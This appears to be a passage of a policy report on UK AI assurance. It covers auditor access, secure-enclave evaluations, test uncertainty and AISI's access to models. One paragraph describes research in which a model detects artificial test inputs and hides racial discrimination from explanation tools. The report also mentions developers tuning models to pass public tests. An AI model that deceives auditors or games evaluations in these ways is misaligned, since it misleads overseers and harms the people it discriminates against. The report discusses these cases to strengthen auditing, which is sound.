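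The auditor has to take the supplier's test results on trust, and they may not include enough detail for her to judge them. She needs the number of women and men tested as well as the percentages. Suppose the supplier reports only that the system shortlisted 20% of women and 30% of men. If the test covered 30 women and 70 men, a gap that wide would arise by chance nearly a third of the time, even in a system that treated both sexes alike. With 300 women and 700 men, it would arise by chance about one time in a thousand.

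If she gets the system's decisions, matched with each applicant's sex, she can do the calculation herself:

- Women: 60 ÷ 300 = 20%
- Men: 210 ÷ 700 = 30%
- Ratio: 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67

The ratio is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but it is only an estimate. With this many applicants, the data fit a true ratio anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.86. The auditor can conclude that women do worse and that chance is an unlikely explanation, but she cannot say why they do worse.

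Now suppose the system rejects everyone whose CV shows a gap in employment and shortlists 40% of the rest. Half of the women (150) and three-quarters of the men (525) have no gap, so the system would shortlist 60 women and 210 men. The rule therefore accounts for the whole difference.

An auditor who had the CVs as well as the decisions might discover this. She could notice that none of the 325 applicants with a gap got through, then confirm that the gap was the reason by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap. But she would first have to think to check employment gaps. Real systems can combine hundreds of features, each with a small effect, and guessing which ones matter is much harder.

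With access to the model and its training data, she would have to guess less. She could see how heavily the model penalises gaps, and find that it learned from past decisions by recruiters who rarely hired anyone with a gap. She could also remove the penalty, score the 1,000 applications again and check whether the difference disappears.

Even with full access, however, the auditor may not fully understand the model. A large neural network has no written rule about employment gaps, only a great many numbers with no obvious meaning, so the auditor would still have to experiment. Examining the model also would not show whether its treatment of employment gaps was lawful. Under the Equality Act, a rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. To assess that justification, the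 auditor needs information about the job that only the employer can provide.

### What auditors miss

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, examined what auditors lose when they can only query a system and see its answers. Access to the system's inner workings lets auditors mount stronger attacks on the model and study more closely how it reaches its outputs. Documents, data and the developer's internal test results help them choose better tests. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results. They reviewed other research rather than giving two groups of auditors different access to the same system and counting the faults each found, which would be more direct evidence.

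*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how a dishonest supplier could exploit limited access. It examines the two explanation tools that Kaye and Dixon later criticised, which feed a model artificial variations of real records and measure how its output changes. The researchers built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone when it received a real defendant's record, but from an irrelevant feature when it detected an artificial one. LIME then attributed the predictions to the irrelevant feature and missed race. The trick also worked on SHAP, though less reliably.

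An auditor who could read the code would have found the switch, but one who could only send test records might have cleared a model that was openly racist in use. The experiment gives auditors who cannot inspect a system a good reason to prefer records of real decisions to artificial CVs, though it does not show that real suppliers use such switches.

### Why firms hold back

DSIT gives several reasons for firms' reluctance, and they call for different remedies.

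| Why a supplier might hold back | What could help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| It fears losing trade secrets or exposing personal data | A secure environment for testing | Both sides still have to agree on each test |
| It does not know what an auditor needs, and fears sharing too much | A guideline for each type of assurance | Unusual systems will not fit the guideline |
| It never kept proper records | A transparency standard that it follows from the start | Nobody can recreate every missing record for an old system |
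| It puts delivery first, or does not see the risks | Customers who ask for evidence | Small customers have little influence |
| It expects a bad result | None of the above | The supplier can still refuse |

The last reason is not in the roadmap. DSIT mostly attributes the problem to caution and poor organisation, which is probably fair to many firms. But a supplier that suspects its system disadvantages women has a strong motive to cite confidentiality, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the concern was genuine.

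### Testing a system without seeing it

The most ambitious remedy is to let an assurer test a system in a place where neither side can copy the other's property. One way is to use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware also produces signed evidence of what software is running, so each side can check the software before sending anything confidential.

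Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that builds privacy software, ran it using its own program, PySyft. The test had four stages:

1. Each organisation prepared its confidential material and a fake version with the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test using the fakes, and submitted the code with rules on what could go in, what could come out and how it could run.
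3. Both organisations reviewed the code and approved it.
4. The real material went into the enclave in encrypted form, the test ran, the result went to the researcher, and the enclave shut down.

However, the pilot used stand-ins for the "real" material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. DSIT cited the pilot in the roadmap as an example of technical solutions for auditors but did not mention these limitations.

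The pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on what to run. With everyone on the same call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the material and run the test. Trask and colleagues also intended to consider how long each organisation took to get permission to take part, but gave no figure. In a commercial audit, the legal work might well take longer than the engineering.

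The technology has since advanced. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested one of its commercial models with confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the parameters of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model they tested, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's answers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report on the project, describes two evaluations. One used private questions from MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, and the other used a set from Singapore's AI safety institute on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

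OpenMined says the 2024 pilot had not reached this milestone, because neither side had put real secrets at risk. The new tests also protect assurers' secrets. For example, a supplier that obtained an auditor's test CVs could adjust its system to do well on them.

For the CV-screening system, the auditor could write a program that counts shortlisted men and women. The supplier would load its model, the employer would load the applications, and the program would output the numbers 60, 300, 210 and 700 without anyone having to hand over the model or the CVs.

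Those numbers would show a gap but not its cause. The Gemini evaluators had the same limitation, since they learned how the model answered but not how it worked. An enclave can in principle run programs that examine a model's parameters or training data, but each new question requires another program for both sides to review. Enclaves therefore suit tests specified in advance better than investigations in which each finding suggests the next step. An enclave also does not by itself prove that the supplier has loaded the model it sells to employers.

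Other projects have used PySyft on data instead of models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to examine a language model's unpublished training data without revealing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that outside researchers used private viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion in a 2023 pilot. These projects are closer to what a bias auditor would want, because personal data is often the hardest thing for a firm to share, but they were still demonstrations with willing partners. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use its own work with OpenMined to inform voluntary standards, which could eventually make such tests more routine.

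### Transparency standards

Secure testing does not help if the supplier never recorded what data it used. A transparency standard addresses that problem earlier by setting out what information developers should make available about a system.

DSIT's example is IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets levels of transparency that an assessor can check, with separate levels for different groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires something like a manual, while higher levels require the system to explain its behaviour. A buyer could specify a level for each group and ask the supplier to prove that the system meets it.

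The roadmap misleadingly states that the standard "requires" all government-funded AI systems to meet appropriate transparency standards. IEEE standards are voluntary, and the IEEE, as an association of engineers, cannot impose conditions on public money. A government department would have to write the standard into its grants or contracts before anyone had to follow it.

### When the buyer cannot see inside either

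So far, the employer has been the party that wants the audit, and the supplier has been the one with the information. Many buyers are in a worse position because they already depend on a system they cannot inspect.

The best recent figures on bought-in AI come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey it ran with its fellow regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms responded, 105 of them to the full survey. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems, up from 33% in 2024. The share was higher among systems that firms classed as highly material, at 53%, up from 35%. The regulators warned that the two surveys differed in scope and respondents, so the increases are less certain than the 2026 levels.

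Limited transparency was named as a major constraint on using outside systems by 34% of respondents, and security and resilience by 40%. Some of the other respondents may also have lacked information but never asked for it, since only around half of the firms in the full survey reported periodic reviews of their systems. After engaging with around 140 firms in 2025, the FCA called it a "challenge" for them to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

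If banks find suppliers opaque despite having compliance departments, large budgets and regulators who ask questions, an employer buying one CV-screening system will probably find them at least as opaque.

The supplier may not have the information either. If it built the system on another company's large language model, it may know how it instructed the model but not what data the model was trained on. The auditor would then need access from a company that has no contract with the employer. A map that assumes one supplier has all the information would already be out of date when published.

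### What a guideline could do about a refusal

A guideline will help most where both sides are willing. At roundtables in February, financial firms told the Bank of England (2026) that negotiations with AI suppliers were slow because suppliers varied in how well they knew the compliance rules the firms had to meet. Some participants expected minimum standards to emerge from the market, but saw a downside to waiting. Several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree on standards. The Consortium could do something similar for assurance. With a standard list for a bias audit, the employer would know what to request, and the supplier would know that its competitors were getting the same request.

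If the supplier still refuses, the employer can do part of the work itself. If it has kept records of its applicants' details and who reached the shortlist, it can calculate the 0.67 without the supplier's help. A good guideline would have employers collect this data from the first day.

The guideline could also make a supplier's refusal to share evidence visible. When a financial auditor cannot get enough evidence on something important, she has to qualify her opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor could similarly be required to list what she asked for, what she received and which conclusions she could not reach for lack of evidence. The Consortium could put that duty in the code of ethics, which would bind registered auditors even though the guideline does not bind suppliers. An employer comparing two products would then see whether each supplier had given the auditor access to its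 model or only a policy document.

Participants in the Bank's roundtables expected switching suppliers to become harder as AI agents spread through a firm's core processes. An employer that asks for access before it buys can make access a term of the contract or choose another product. If it waits two years to ask, it may have to accept a refusal.

None of this would compel a supplier with plenty of other customers. The ICO can order a firm to hand over information in a data protection investigation, but a private auditor cannot use that power. Even AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and a private auditor has far less to offer a developer in return.

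## Test methods, measurement and the most capable AI systems

Even if the supplier of the CV-screening system gives the auditor everything she asks for, she still needs reliable tests, which exist for only some of the things an employer wants to know.

A test is easiest to trust when the tester knows the right answer. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL helps police forces by testing how well facial recognition works for different demographic groups. A tester can do this with photographs of people whose identities she knows. An auditor has no right answer to check a CV score against, but can still test narrower questions, such as whether the system shortlists men and women at different rates or reads their qualifications correctly. Assurers can run tests like these now, without new science, but they can easily overstate the results.

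### What measurement science adds

Metrologists, the scientists who specialise in measurement, expect a result to come with a definition of the quantity measured, a procedure that others can repeat and a statement of the uncertainty. If a supplier claims that its system reads applicants' qualifications correctly 90% of the time, meeting that standard would mean defining a correct reading, describing the test so that others can repeat it and stating the uncertainty in the 90% figure.

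The tester first has to define "correctly". The system might find a degree but get the grade wrong, or find four qualifications out of five. Two testers could report 90% and 75% for the same outputs because only one counted partial answers as passes.

She also has to decide what counts as part of the system. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the public sector, separates evaluation of the AI model from testing of the whole system, including its data flows and user interface. This matters here because even a good model will miss a degree listed on the second page of a CV if the software around it drops that page.

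The procedure has to specify the CVs and the software's version and settings. A system built on a large language model may give different results for the same CV on different days, so the tester should also record how many times she ran each one.

Finally, she has to state the uncertainty. Say the system passes 90 of 100 test cases. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives the limits of a 95% interval as:

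(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the pass rate (0.9), n is the number of cases (100) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from roughly 83% to 94%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the system's true pass rate. Another system that passed 85 cases would not clearly be worse, since two equally good systems would differ by at least five cases more than a quarter of the time. With 1,000 cases and the same pass rate, the interval would narrow to about 88% to 92%.

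That interval applies only to CVs like those in the test. Suppose 80 of the 100 test CVs listed British qualifications and 20 listed foreign ones, and the system passed 78 of the first group and 12 of the second. An employer with half its applicants from abroad should expect a pass rate of about 79%, which is below the bottom of the interval. A bigger test with the same mix of CVs would narrow the interval around 90%, but the result would be no more relevant to this employer.

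*Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) makes the same point about tests in general. Buyers need to know the test conditions and how far the results apply to them, because they may use the system with different data, in a different workflow or with less human oversight.

Metrologists make results comparable through a method called traceability. An engineer checks a shop's scales against a reference weight that has itself been checked against a better one, and so on back to a primary standard. NPL's *National Metrology Institutes in artificial intelligence machine learning* suggests applying traceability throughout an AI system's life, so that users can quantify their confidence in its data and algorithms.

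Fairness has no reference standard like the weights used to calibrate scales, which limits this attractive idea. An employer could do well on the ratio between two shortlisting rates and badly on the difference between them. Metrologists can work out how precisely an auditor has measured either, but they have no special authority on which one matters, which is partly a question of law and ethics.

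### NPL's Centre for AI Measurement

On 29 January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL. IT Pro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* put its government funding at £10.5 million. The Centre does its own research and helps companies and researchers develop and pilot technical assurance tools. NPL hopes this will bring the tools to market faster.

NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November at its site in Teddington. The Centre's programme covers the science of AI testing, help for firms that want to try new assurance methods in real settings, and better coordination among the people involved. The title of one talk, "From frameworks to protocols: Bridging the AI measurement gap", fairly describes the problem. AI assurance has many frameworks that list sensible principles but few protocols that two testers could follow and get the same result.

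NPL has written frameworks of this kind itself. Its *Getting the measure of AI* recommends a "shift from measuring models to measuring real world impacts". That would be valuable for the CV-screening system, because the employer cares about who gets hired and how well they do. But somebody would have to decide which impacts to count, follow people for months or years, and separate the system's influence from the recruiters'.

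In September, before the launch, NPL opened a call for evidence to help the Centre decide which testing problems to tackle first. It invited responses from assurers, developers, buyers, researchers, regulators and standards bodies. According to Crick, the questionnaire asked all respondents what they could not currently test, what prevented them from testing it and where public support would help. The call focused on methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure, and closed on 9 October. NPL does not appear to have published the responses.

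The Centre was still choosing its first problems four months into the Consortium's year, so it is unlikely to have many validated protocols by summer 2027, when the skills framework is due. This gives some support to DSIT's decision not to begin by certifying methods. But the Consortium doesn't need to wait for the Centre before requiring technical testers to define what they measured, give an interval and describe the test cases, because the statistics involved are decades old.

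The Centre and the Consortium have people in common, which should make it easier to work together. According to NPL, Dame Wendy Hall, one of the Consortium's two independent experts, is also NPL's strategic adviser for AI. She is a fellow of BCS as well, so she has ties to two of the Consortium's core members.

NPL also listed a government keynote by Catherine Page, who leads on AI adoption policy at the business department. Her role at the launch suggests the department is now responsible for at least the measurement side of assurance, although ministers do not seem to have confirmed this.

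### What the Innovation Fund has paid for

The Centre is part of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. DSIT promised that the fund's first round would open for applications in spring 2026, but in the autumn it was still unclear whether it had opened. For its 28 September meeting, techUK planned a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The notice for NPL's November launch still referred to "future funding and support opportunities".

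As of early December, no grant to an assurance firm or research team appears to have been announced, and the only identifiable commitment is the Centre. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry last updated in July, lists the fund as active but names no recipients.

How much money remains depends on where the Centre's £10.5 million comes from. NPL calls the Centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and IT Pro says it is part of the fund, but neither says that the fund pays for all of it. If it does, only £500,000 is left for everyone else. That is about as much as the government awarded for bias auditing in its 2024 Fairness Innovation Challenge, according to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. But the Centre may pass on some of its money as grants, which would fit NPL's mention of funding opportunities.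 The government could clear this up by publishing a breakdown.

Grants may also do little to help the employer with the CV-screening system. The fund supports research, pilots and prototypes that address the risks of "high-capability" AI, and ordinary recruitment software may not qualify. The fund's focus makes more sense for systems that act on their own, because assurers have fewer established methods for testing them.

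### Systems that change after the test

Most of the audits described so far assess one version of a system on one date. The supplier might update the software a week later. A system can also get worse without an update, because the world has changed. For example, a model that forecasts water demand may become less accurate after a housing estate is built nearby.

Buckley, summarising techUK's November 2026 paper on critical national infrastructure, argues for "continuous assurance", or ongoing monitoring instead of a one-off assessment. Energy, water and transport companies already use AI to forecast demand, detect anomalies and run more efficiently, and a mistake in these systems could affect far more people than a bad hiring decision.

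The idea of continuous assurance already exists in government. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) describes guidance that covers testing at every stage, from planning to monitoring after deployment, and includes a principle on checking for change over time.

For the CV-screening system, continuous assurance might work like this:

1. The supplier records every change to the software, and the employer records every shortlisting decision.
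2. Each month, somebody calculates an agreed set of measures, such as the ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates.
3. If a measure crosses a threshold, an assurer investigates.
4. Before a major update goes live, the assurer repeats the original tests.

The thresholds are hard to set. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a system that has not changed has a 46% chance of triggering at least one in a year. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the employer would take longer to notice a real problem. Small employers would struggle most, because they may receive too few applications in a month to tell whether the system has changed.

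Cost is another difficulty with continuous monitoring. techUK's members include companies that sell assurance, and monitoring would bring them income every month instead of once a year. That is a reason to ask which systems need continuous checks, though it doesn't make techUK's argument wrong. If the supplier rarely updates a system and the employer uses it twice a year, a fresh test each time would probably be enough.

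Buckley also reports that most infrastructure companies buy AI instead of building it, and that reusable evidence could save buyers and suppliers from repeating work. Only some evidence can be reused this way. Ten water companies that buy the same model don't each need to check how the supplier tests its updates, but each needs to know how the model performs on its own network, for the same reason that the employer with many foreign applicants could not rely on the 90%. Assurers would have to mark clearly which findings a second buyer can reuse.

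Continuous assurance would also change the outside assurer's job. She can't be on site all year, so the employer's own staff would do most of the monitoring and she would check whether they did it properly. If she did the monitoring herself under a long contract, her work would be closer to an in-house job than an annual audit is, and she would depend more on that employer's fees. The Consortium's code of ethics will need to cover both arrangements.

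Incidents at other companies are useful evidence, and techUK wants the government to include AI in existing incident-reporting schemes rather than create new ones. It also wants existing sector regulators to oversee AI in infrastructure. It thinks the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill can draw attention to the issue but is not the right law for governing AI. Under sector regulation, an assurer working for both a water company and a railway would deal with two regulators, so techUK also asks regulators to publish shared expectations for assurance.

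### AI agents

An AI agent takes actions as well as producing answers. If the supplier replaces its scoring software with an agent, the agent might interview applicants, email them and book meetings with recruiters.

Deloitte's *The role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem* argues that agents making thousands of decisions a day undermine periodic testing, written documentation and evidence from interviews. Deloitte sells assurance, so it too would benefit if assurance became continuous. Its conclusion is reasonable, but the number of decisions is not the main reason for it, because a random sample of 1,000 decisions gives about as precise an estimate whether the agent makes 10,000 a week or a million.

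Errors accumulate when an AI agent takes a long sequence of actions. Suppose an agent has to take ten steps to arrange an interview and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will complete the task without a mistake only about 90% of the time. In practice, an early error may make later ones more likely, so testers need to observe complete tasks as well as single steps.

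Tests can also miss rare errors. If the agent gets through 1,000 test interviews without a serious mistake, the tester can be 95% confident only that it makes such mistakes in fewer than about 0.3% of interviews. An employer could still have up to six serious mistakes in a month of 2,000 interviews. To find them, the employer would need to review real interviews and give applicants an easy way to complain.

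According to Buckley, techUK's paper calls for legal, risk, technical and governance staff to develop a common language for agents. This aim is modest but probably the right place to begin, because a lawyer and an engineer who disagree about what counts as a serious mistake will not agree on how often an agent makes one.

### How AISI's work differs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of government with the most experience of testing very capable models. It studies the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and develops ways to reduce the risks. In a recent project on how well AI models carry out cyber tasks, it found that two leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

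This helps a government plan its cyber defences, but an employer can't use it to judge whether a CV score is fair. The supplier's system could discriminate even if it is built on a model that AISI has tested thoroughly for misuse.

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a further £120 million for AISI, almost 11 times the entire Innovation Fund. The money is for research, testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

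| | AISI | Centre for AI Measurement | The Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The most advanced AI models | Methods for testing AI | The people who check AI |
| A typical question | Could this model help someone carry out a cyber attack? | How uncertain is this test result? | Is this auditor competent and honest? |
| Public money announced in 2026 | A further £120 million | £10.5 million | None |

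Despite its funding, AISI still depends on developers' goodwill for access to models. In September 2026, two of the most important developers stopped giving it at least some models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to these either.

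Politico revealed on 24 September that the reason was a White House request that both companies keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

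Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption probably lasted longer for Anthropic's models. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can test it like any other customer, but by then it is too late to get a dangerous flaw fixed before the public has access. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 even as a customer.

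*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. A British law could compel a reluctant company to share its models, but in September the obstacle was a request from the White House. If the White House made the same request again, an American company could face contradictory demands from the British and American governments.

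### Should AISI anchor the assurance market?

The interruption is partly why Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want AISI to do more than test models before release. Their first proposal is that AISI support the UK's assurance industry in two ways.

AISI maintains Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which several other countries' safety institutes and independent evaluators already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard tool for assurance firms, public bodies and AI developers. New firms would then spend less on building their own testing software, and British firms could recruit people who already knew how to use Inspect.

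The other is to help create demand. Some buyers, particularly in critical infrastructure, will need "sovereign assurance" from domestic firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. AISI would help to set the requirements, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. Government buyers could then choose from a list of suppliers, and the firms could use the certificate to win private customers. UKAS would usually call this accreditation. DSIT judged in 2025 that the market was too varied for general requirements, but a scheme limited to evaluating advanced models in infrastructure might avoid that objection because the firms would be doing similar work.

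Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate and keep paying for Inspect, and that AISI would have to avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they call "its most critical asset". They expect that a shift away from testing before release would free up some of those staff.

That shift could have another drawback, because private assurers mostly can't test unreleased models. The government also seems to want more of this testing, since its description of the extra £120 million mentions technical standards and testing new systems, but not assurance firms.

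NPL is probably better placed than AISI to do much of this work. NPL's Centre already has money to help companies develop assurance methods, and NPL has long experience of measurement. AISI is better placed where the work involves advanced models, and infrastructure companies that adopt AI agents may well need its expertise. Its experience is less relevant to the rest of the market. Inspect can put thousands of questions to a language model and record the answers, but someone auditing the CV-screening system also has to compare applicants' records and find out how recruiters use the scores.

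DSIT's estimate of 12,500 jobs covers the whole assurance sector, including people who audit ordinary business software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give AISI too much credit when they link it and the 2023 AI safety summit to an "organic ecosystem" that has created those jobs.

Shared tools also carry risks. If every firm used Inspect with the same standard tests, a flaw in one test would produce the same wrong result everywhere, and an assessment by a second firm would not reveal it. Developers could also tune their models to do well on tests that anyone can download.

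A smaller version of the proposal would need less political effort. AISI could keep developing Inspect and publish more of its methods, as a research body normally would. NPL could check whether popular tests give repeatable results and how uncertain those results are. The Consortium could then expect people who test language models to know how to use such tools and recognise when a system needs a test that nobody has written yet.

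## Data standards and recognition abroad

By the end of the first year, the Consortium's fourth workstream should recommend which data standards to adopt and how to make the skills framework and professional standards work abroad. An auditor testing the CV-screening system relies on data that other people collected, and she may also want to sell her work outside the UK. BCS plans to draw on its own work with the IEEE as well as SFIA, but has not named any data standards.

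### What a data standard fixes

A data standard is an agreed set of rules for recording data, so that people who did not collect the data can still use them properly. For an assurer, the rules need to cover:

- *Description*: what each field means and which values it can take. If one employer counts everyone it offered a job as "hired" and another counts only those who started work, a model trained on both sets of records will learn from inconsistent examples.
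- *Provenance*: where each record came from, who has changed it, and on what terms the supplier may use it.
- *Quality*: how to measure properties such as completeness and accuracy, so that two suppliers' figures mean the same thing. ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning, covers measures of this kind.

In the earlier example, the system shortlisted 60 of 300 women and 210 of 700 men. Suppose 100 of the rejected women applied through an agency for people returning from career breaks, and the agency did not record their sex. The auditor would count 60 shortlisted women out of 200, or 30%, the same rate as for men. The gap would disappear even though the file was 90% complete. She could not detect this from a completeness score alone, but she could see from a provenance record that all the missing entries came from one agency.

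### Qualifications, test reports and certificates

A British assurer might seek recognition abroad for her qualification, a report on a system she has tested, or a certificate her firm has issued. Different people decide whether to recognise each one.

| | What it tells a foreign client | Who decides whether it counts | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal qualification | The assurer is competent | The client, unless the law restricts the job | No automatic recognition, but clients can accept it |
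| Test report | What she found in one system | Whoever has to rely on the findings | A supplier can use it as evidence |
| Certificate | A system or organisation meets set requirements | The buyer if the scheme is voluntary, the law if it is not | A UK body cannot issue the certificates that EU law requires |

British professionals lost automatic recognition of their qualifications in the EU on 1 January 2021, according to the UK government's *Recognition of UK professional qualifications in EU member states*. In *Qualifications*, the trade minister Chris Bryant (2026) told Parliament that the UK and the EU had promised in 2025 to hold talks on recognition. Minutes published by the UK government (2026) show that officials were still setting up those talks in late January.

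The talks will probably do little for AI assurers because they concern regulated professions, and a voluntary register would not make AI assurance one. But because AI assurance is unregulated, a client in Dublin can accept a British qualification without anyone's permission. The client only has to understand what the qualification means, so a framework that uses internationally familiar skills and levels would help.

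Shared vocabulary would help too. techUK's *DSIT Secretary of State Announces RTA AI Assurance Initiative* (2024) reported that terms differed between sectors and countries, and that the government planned a "Terminology Tool for Responsible AI" to define the main ones. Without shared definitions, a foreign client might take the British government's loose use of "third-party audit" in the strict sense.

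Accreditation can help test reports gain recognition abroad. National accreditation bodies assess one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so a foreign client can rely on UKAS's judgement of a British laboratory. This helps only with the kinds of testing that UKAS accredits, and in 2025 DSIT described accreditation for AI assurance as limited in scope.

### How conformity assessment works under the EU's AI Act

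The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, has to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment covers matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

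Some assessments must involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to do this work. Most high-risk uses do not need one, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant European standards | 2 December 2027 |
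| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever has to assess the product, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The supplier of the CV-screening system would therefore assess itself. *Annex VI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the supplier to check its quality management system, compare its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it developed and monitors the system as those documents describe. The supplier then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which indicates to buyers that a product meets EU rules. An EU employer still has to trust the supplier's checks, although the supplier risks a fine if it breaks the rules.

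The European Commission could change this without a new act of the European Parliament. It can bring notified bodies into the assessment of recruitment and other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available. If it did so for recruitment, the market for outside checks would grow, but much of the new work would go to notified bodies.

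### The delay

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

A provider that follows one of these "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). If the standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, providers of those systems will have to use a notified body.

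The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. If the supplier launches its CV-screening system in the EU before 2 December 2027, the system need not meet the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Her description is a little harsh, since the amendments also simplify some paperwork and move AI in machinery largely to separate rules. But the main requirements remain, so British suppliers selling in the EU would be unwise to treat the delay as a repeal.

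### What a British assurer can do in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be a legal entity in an EU member state. *Article 39* allows a body from elsewhere to do the same work only if the EU has an agreement with its country. *Recital 127* encourages the Commission to seek such agreements, but none with the UK covers this work.

The UK proposed mutual recognition of conformity assessment in 2025, but the European Commission dismissed the idea, according to Encompass' *Alignment on goods*. There seems to have been no progress since. The Consortium cannot solve this problem by writing a better framework, because only the British government and the EU can conclude a treaty.

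A large British organisation can get round the obstacle by opening an office in the EU, but a ten-person assurance firm could hardly afford to. BSI, for example, already has a notified body for medical devices in the Netherlands. Under the 2026 amendments, a body that assesses such products can also assess the AI inside them if national authorities have already confirmed its independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

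That firm can still find work in the larger part of the market, where providers assess their own systems. The Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, 2026). A British supplier with customers in Dublin could pay a British auditor to test its system for bias and include the auditor's report in its technical documents. The report would have no special legal status, and the supplier would remain responsible for the assessment.

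However, the auditor might not be able to see all the data. The amended Act lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity and disability, to look for bias when no other data will do. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data, which seems to prevent the provider from sending it to an outside auditor. The auditor could write the test and let the provider run it, but she would then need a way to confirm that the provider ran the right test on the right data. The Consortium's guidelines on information access will have to address this to be useful to firms that sell in the EU.

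### The US and Singapore

The US has no single federal scheme for assuring AI systems or recognising the people who do it. NIST's risk management framework is voluntary, and states and cities make some rules. New York City, for example, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. The city sets conditions for the auditor's independence but does not license auditors.

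The US has no national body that British assurers can ask for recognition. They have to satisfy individual clients and learn the local rules, which may specify how to calculate bias. This is easier than becoming a notified body in the EU, but a British title would give them no legal advantage over an American auditor without one. In 2024 DSIT planned to work with NIST and NPL on a common understanding of assurance, which could make British reports easier for Americans to use without requiring anyone to accept them.

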